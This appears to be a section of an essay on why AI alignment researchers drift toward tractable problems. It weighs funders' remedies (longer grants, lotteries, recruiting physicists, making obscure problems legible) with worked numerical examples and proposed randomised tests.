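The end of the grant provides a further test. Someone who chose a hard problem in the first year because her income was safe has more reason to want a quick paper in the fourth, when she must start looking for her next post. If grant holders without a next post return to tractable problems as the end approaches, and those who have one do not, incentives are the likely cause, since habit would give them no reason to change at that point.

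## Choosing the remedy that fits the cause

Most funders will guess the cause before all these results are in, then pay for longer grants, a new course or different recruits. The outcome will depend on whether they guessed right and on how the remedy works.

### How the remedies work and how they misfire

If newcomers learn from their early projects to look for quick results, mentors can give some of them a first project with no obvious route to a paper. A programme can also rotate fellows between mentors, so that they see several ways of choosing a problem before any one becomes a habit.

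Newcomers can practise choosing problems too. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), the alignment theorist tsvibt recommends inventing a complete plan for a safe and useful AI, then looking for the basic reason it can't work, and doing this five or ten times as often as one otherwise would. He also recommends that mentors keep their advice abstract, like a climbing coach who suggests trying more varied methods rather than saying where to put each foot. The advice comes from about a decade of work on the hard problem and some mentoring "with unknown success", so nobody knows whether the exercise changes what people later work on. Wentworth, in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, is less hopeful about such advice. He thinks most people who aren't already convinced that they should tackle the field's most important problems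 will have to learn it the hard way.

Retraining researchers to work on hard problems won't keep them in the field if funders drop them. Suppose a funder renews only grants that have led to a paper, and 80% of people working on tractable problems publish in time, compared with 20% of those working on hard ones. If a course moves ten people from tractable to hard problems, the number expected to keep their grants falls from eight to two, and the field loses most of the people the course retrained.

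If selection is the cause, the remedy is to change who enters the field or who stays. An admissions panel could stop marking down physicists for lacking machine learning experience, or ask applicants to explain why an open problem is hard. A funder could change who stays by supporting people who show good judgement but have no output. In Wentworth's story, Alice learned why her problem was hard and left for technical governance. A year of funding to look for another way into the hard problems might have kept her.

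New recruits will drift toward tractable problems if the rewards stay the same. Suppose a panel finds 20 people who would choose tractable problems only 30% of the time if nobody rewarded legible results (a = −0.4 in the model of a researcher's choice). If the reward adds 0.8 to the sum, they will choose tractable problems 70% of the time, so 14 of the 20 will work on them instead of the six the panel expected. The available jobs may also push recruits toward tractable problems. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a report on what employers want, found that the large AI companies have high demand for strong experimentalists with machine learning backgrounds, and that strong conceptual thinkers take a long time to develop.

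Remedies for incentives change what a researcher gains or loses by choosing a hard problem. A longer grant gives her more time before she must show results. A funder who judges the attempt as well as the result can renew her grant even if she doesn't solve the problem. In a partial lottery, a panel removes the proposals that aren't good enough and draws the winners at random from the rest. The unusual proposal that scored 6.6 and lost to a familiar one with a 7 would then have the same chance of funding, and applicants would have less reason to play it safe.

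None of this helps much with people who no longer see hard questions. The chess players who missed the shorter win were already looking for it, and more time alone might not have helped them. A lottery can choose only from the proposals people submit. If 28 of 30 acceptable proposals concern tractable problems and there is money for ten, on average fewer than one grant will go to a hard problem. Even where incentives are the cause, changing them may have only a modest effect, since the biomedical researchers with long-term funding that tolerated failure changed their topics only somewhat more than others did.

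### Physicists in a community of their own

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the intelligence and technical skill of a physics postdoc. He doesn't insist on a physics doctorate, and has only an undergraduate degree himself, but he thinks a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, gives people less general technical skill. He would also have the recruits form a community mostly separate from the current field, where progress on the core problems would get the attention that other work gets now.

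A recruit who joined the mainstream would probably hear something different. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 200 people hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a field "moving from open-ended research questions toward concrete problems", such as auditable safety standards. A physicist who wanted colleagues' respect there would have reason to bring a concrete problem.

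The plan changes who does the research, whom they learn from and what their colleagues admire. If the physicists were making progress on hard problems five years later, any of these changes could be the reason. To find out which mattered, a funder could place some of the physicists in ordinary alignment teams and some machine learning researchers in the physicists' community, all on the same grants. If the physicists took up hard problems equally often in both places, recruiting them would have been enough. If the machine learning researchers in the physicists' community also took up hard problems, the surroundings or the rewards must have mattered.

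Even a funder who only wants progress has reason to find out which part worked. Recruiting physicists and maintaining a separate community both cost money, and another funder might copy only the part that did nothing.

One reviewer of the essay summed up the proposal as "recruit smarter people to the field" and called it neither interesting nor insightful. Separation also has a drawback that Wentworth doesn't discuss. An organiser of ILIAD, the theory conference he praises, was uneasy about its role in what he called a culture war. He defended work on sparse coding, debate and the supervision of AI systems, and feared that dismissing it would antagonise people and make theory harder to promote. He also quoted a colleague who said that people who reject the mainstream approach have to show that they can do better. The colleague also said that building something tangible is partly a way to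 find out whether an attractive idea is true, and a separate community could lose that check.

Another theorist answered that mainstream work was valuable but much less neglected, so an additional researcher would contribute more by working on theory. The theorist shared Wentworth's worry that as mainstream methods dominate, theorists will find it harder to attract people and money or to keep up a coherent discussion among themselves. That is a fair argument for giving theorists their own meetings, but they needn't stay away from everyone else's.

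### What ILIAD has produced

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference in Berkeley in 2024. According to Iliad (2025), the organisation behind it, the first issue of the proceedings contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months to appear. The organisers received enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and thought the quality was good overall. But they had assigned reviewers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and keeping a consistent standard was harder than expected.

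A second conference followed in 2025, and Iliad's *Announcing ILIADIII: AENEID* (2026) invited 150 to 200 people to a third in August 2026. Iliad also runs a month-long course with more mathematics and less coding than ARENA, a well-known course in alignment engineering. The April 2026 course took 16 of 40 applicants, and Iliad looks mainly for mathematical expertise. Someone with undergraduate calculus and probability, and self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, was told he would probably have got into the April course, though the bar might change. His mathematical background is well below that of a physics postdoc, so the course is weak evidence about Wentworth's recruiting advice.

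The programme still relies on ordinary funding. PIBBSS, a research organisation that works with Iliad, describes a six-week residency in which mathematicians develop a research proposal. Iliad then helps them submit it to outside funders. Even if the residents spend those six weeks among people who admire hard problems, their income for the next year depends on a funder who may prefer a paper.

These conferences and courses show that theory can attract people and that they will write papers for a venue that welcomes them, but not that anyone moved from a tractable problem to a hard one. Wentworth says many people at ILIAD were already making progress on core problems, so the conference may mostly bring existing theorists together.

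A mathematical programme may also favour tractable problems. In tsvibt's view, anyone who talks only about "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will stumble around under a streetlight, because minds are too big and strange for such methods. He compares most agent foundations research to ancient Greek mathematicians playing with ideas when the task is to reach the moon. Their ideas lead towards calculus, which a moon mission needs, but take a very long time to get there. If he is right, selecting researchers for mathematical strength might only shift their preference from tractable benchmarks to tractable theorems.

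### Can funders recognise a serious attempt?

Several of these remedies depend on funders being able to distinguish someone who has struggled with a hard problem from someone who has done very little. The community in Gross and Bergstrom's model can't do this. In the debate over Wentworth's essay, one participant thought funders could get more people seriously working on hard problems, but another doubted that any large funder could tell who was really trying.

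Suppose 100 researchers finish their grants with nothing to publish, and only 30 of them made a serious attempt. A reviewer who judges 80% of each group correctly will renew 24 of the serious researchers and 14 of the other 70, so 63% of the renewals go to serious researchers. If only ten had made a serious attempt, the same reviewer would renew eight of them and 18 of the other 90, and only 31% of the renewals would go to serious researchers. The second case becomes more likely once people learn that the funder renews grants that produced nothing to publish.

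It would help to have a written account of which approaches the researcher tried, why each one failed and what the failure rules out for other people. Alice could have written a useful one. But people learn to write whatever gets them paid, and someone may need only a week to produce a fluent account of why a problem is hard from other people's work. To guard against this, a reviewer could question the researcher in person or check whether the account contains an obstacle that specialists had missed.

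Specialists may also disagree about what counts as an attempt. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes how alignment research can be too concrete for its findings to apply to more advanced AI in time, or too abstract for them to connect with practice in time. What counts as too concrete or too abstract depends on what a person expects advanced AI to be like, so one reviewer may see a project as a serious attempt while another sees it as an evasion.

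A funder can find out how bad this problem is by sending the same anonymous accounts to several reviewers. If the reviewers agree barely more often than chance, their judgement adds little, and the funder might as well draw lots among researchers who have met some basic standard. Three reviews and a summary would cost only about $700 at the rates Iliad planned for its second issue, which were about $200 for a useful review and another $100 for a reviewer's own summary of the paper.

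Some hard projects can be made easier to judge in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a project on a method for making the results of training more predictable. The team will test whether a particular change speeds up the method, and whether predictability gives practical control over what a model learns. Even if both answers were no, a funder could tell whether the team had tried. A researcher who is still working out her question can't offer a plan like that, and a funder who demanded one would push her back towards tractable problems.

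### Making obscure problems legible

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai proposes helping people in power see the safety problems they miss. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or commonly overlooked. He argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand remains open, but may well release it with an illegible one unsolved.

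Work on legible problems can therefore do harm. Suppose the legible problem will take ten years to solve and the obscure one 15, and leaders will release a powerful system as soon as the legible one is solved. If extra research solves the legible problem in six years, the release comes four years earlier, when the obscure problem is still nine years from a solution instead of five. If somebody explains the obscure problem to the leaders instead, they wait until year 15. Wei Dai therefore thinks that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He ranks making it legible above working on it directly, because leaders who don't understand a problem are unlikely to adopt its solution.

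Explaining a hard problem better may persuade funders to offer money for it, which will attract researchers who follow rewards. But funders who understand a problem may still be unable to judge progress on it. A funder may fully grasp why it matters how a mind holds values, and still have no idea whether two years of work on the question have achieved anything. If researchers avoid hard problems because they need results to show, a better explanation won't bring them back, because it leaves that incentive unchanged.

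Several commenters rejected the assumption that leaders will wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which the company's chatbot praised Hitler. Wei Dai replied that his argument still holds for any problems that would delay a release. That keeps the argument valid, but if few problems would delay a release, explaining one more to leaders achieves little.

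Others objected to dividing problems into legible and illegible, because legibility is a matter of degree and working on a half-understood problem may be the best way to make it clear. A legible problem may also have to be solved before an illegible one. Wei Dai attributes a version of this argument to Paul Christiano, who could defend work on aligning current models as preparation for aligning more capable ones. The commenter who mentioned the Pentagon contract also suspected that many obscure problems are neglected for good reason, and warned that the argument for working on them might pull scarce researchers off urgent work. But another commenter thought that progress on legible problems often makes the obscure ones worse, and gave training on human ratings as the main example.

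In a follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Wei Dai lists the problems he has tried to make clear over the years and finds it hard not to feel some hopelessness about getting all of them across to the people who matter. He says the main weakness of his approach is his limited reach outside LessWrong. A critic there had lost faith in making leaders understand things that it isn't profitable for them to understand, which is a problem with leaders' incentives rather than researchers'. Wei Dai suggests that it may be more useful to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, which would give them a reason for caution without having to follow each argument.

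### Which remedy to try first

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that incentives cause the excess preference, a 30% chance that selection does and a 20% chance that habit does. The remedy that matches the cause would cut the excess by 20 percentage points, and either of the others would cut it by 2. The three remedies cost the same, and the funder can afford only one.

| Remedy aimed at | Calculation | Expected cut in points |
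|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 | 11 |
| Selection | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 | 7.4 |
| Habit | 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 | 5.6 |

Without further evidence, the funder should change the incentives. If it could learn the cause first, it would always choose the matching remedy and cut the excess by 20 points, which is 9 points more than it would expect to cut without knowing. A funder who was 90% sure that incentives were the cause would expect a cut of 18.2 points without a test, so a test could add at most 1.8 points.

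Real tests are sometimes wrong, and they take time. If a test identifies the right cause 80% of the time, following it gives an expected cut of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2, or 16.4 points. Suppose the test takes two years and any remedy works from the day it starts. Over ten years, testing first gives eight years at 16.4 points, or 131 point-years, compared with 110 for changing incentives at once. Over five years, testing first gives 49 point-years compared with 55, so the funder does better by acting now. People who expect powerful AI within a few years therefore have less reason to wait for a test, even if they are just as unsure about the cause.

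The funder may be able to change incentives now, run the test at the same time, and switch remedies if the result suggests a different cause. This is better than acting without a test or waiting for the result, provided the funder can afford it and switching is easy. It is easier to replace a course that runs every summer than to withdraw a promise of five years' salary. Testing first therefore makes most sense when a remedy is expensive or hard to reverse, and when the result would change the funder's choice.

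A funder could split the same budget equally among all three remedies. If each then has a third of its usual effect, the cut is (20 + 2 + 2) / 3, or 8 points, whatever the cause. That is less than the 11 points the funder can expect from changing incentives alone, but a funder who wants to avoid the risk of a cut of only 2 might still prefer it.

The calculation changes if either of two causes is enough to sustain the preference. Suppose that, out of 100 researchers, 40 would work on tractable problems in any case and 20 never would. For the other 40, the personal leaning a is −0.5, habit and the reward each add 1, and a positive sum means they choose tractable problems. The sum is 1.5 with both causes present and 0.5 with only one, so removing one doesn't change their choice. Removing both lowers the sum to −0.5, and they no longer choose tractable problems.

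| | Usual training | Training that breaks the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual short grants | 80 | 80 |
| Long grants without conditions | 80 | 40 |

A funder who tried long grants one year and new training the next would see no change either time and might decide that neither matters, even though the two together would move 40 people. When single remedies have failed and there is good reason to think both causes are present, it makes sense to pay for both remedies at once.

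### Introducing a remedy so that it is also a test

The same table describes an experiment. Suppose 80 researchers qualify for long grants and there is money for 40. The funder draws the winners by lot, keeps the losers on ordinary short grants, and offers the new training to a random half of each. With 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 40%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% would take about 80 people in each group, so several funders might have to run the same scheme.

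A funder that plans to give every researcher a long grant can still test whether long grants change which problems people choose. It can pick half the researchers at random to start now and fund the rest two years later, using the second group as a comparison until then. The second group may behave differently because they know the money is coming, so the funder should record which problems everyone is working on before it announces the plan.

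Testing new admission criteria requires a different arrangement, because the old and new intakes must have the same mentors and funding. A programme could fill half its places using the old criteria and half using the new ones. If the second group chooses more hard problems at first but returns to tractable ones as its grants run out, the programme has found the right people but still has to change the rewards.

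Existing programmes could start with a smaller step. Iliad (2026) announced three more fellowship cohorts starting between October and December, with one application form for all three. The form could include the question suggested for MATS, which is what problem applicants would work on if their funding were secure. If Iliad asked both the fellows and the applicants it narrowly rejected the same question a year later, it could begin to tell whether the fellowship changes what people want to work on or mainly attracts people who already had those preferences.
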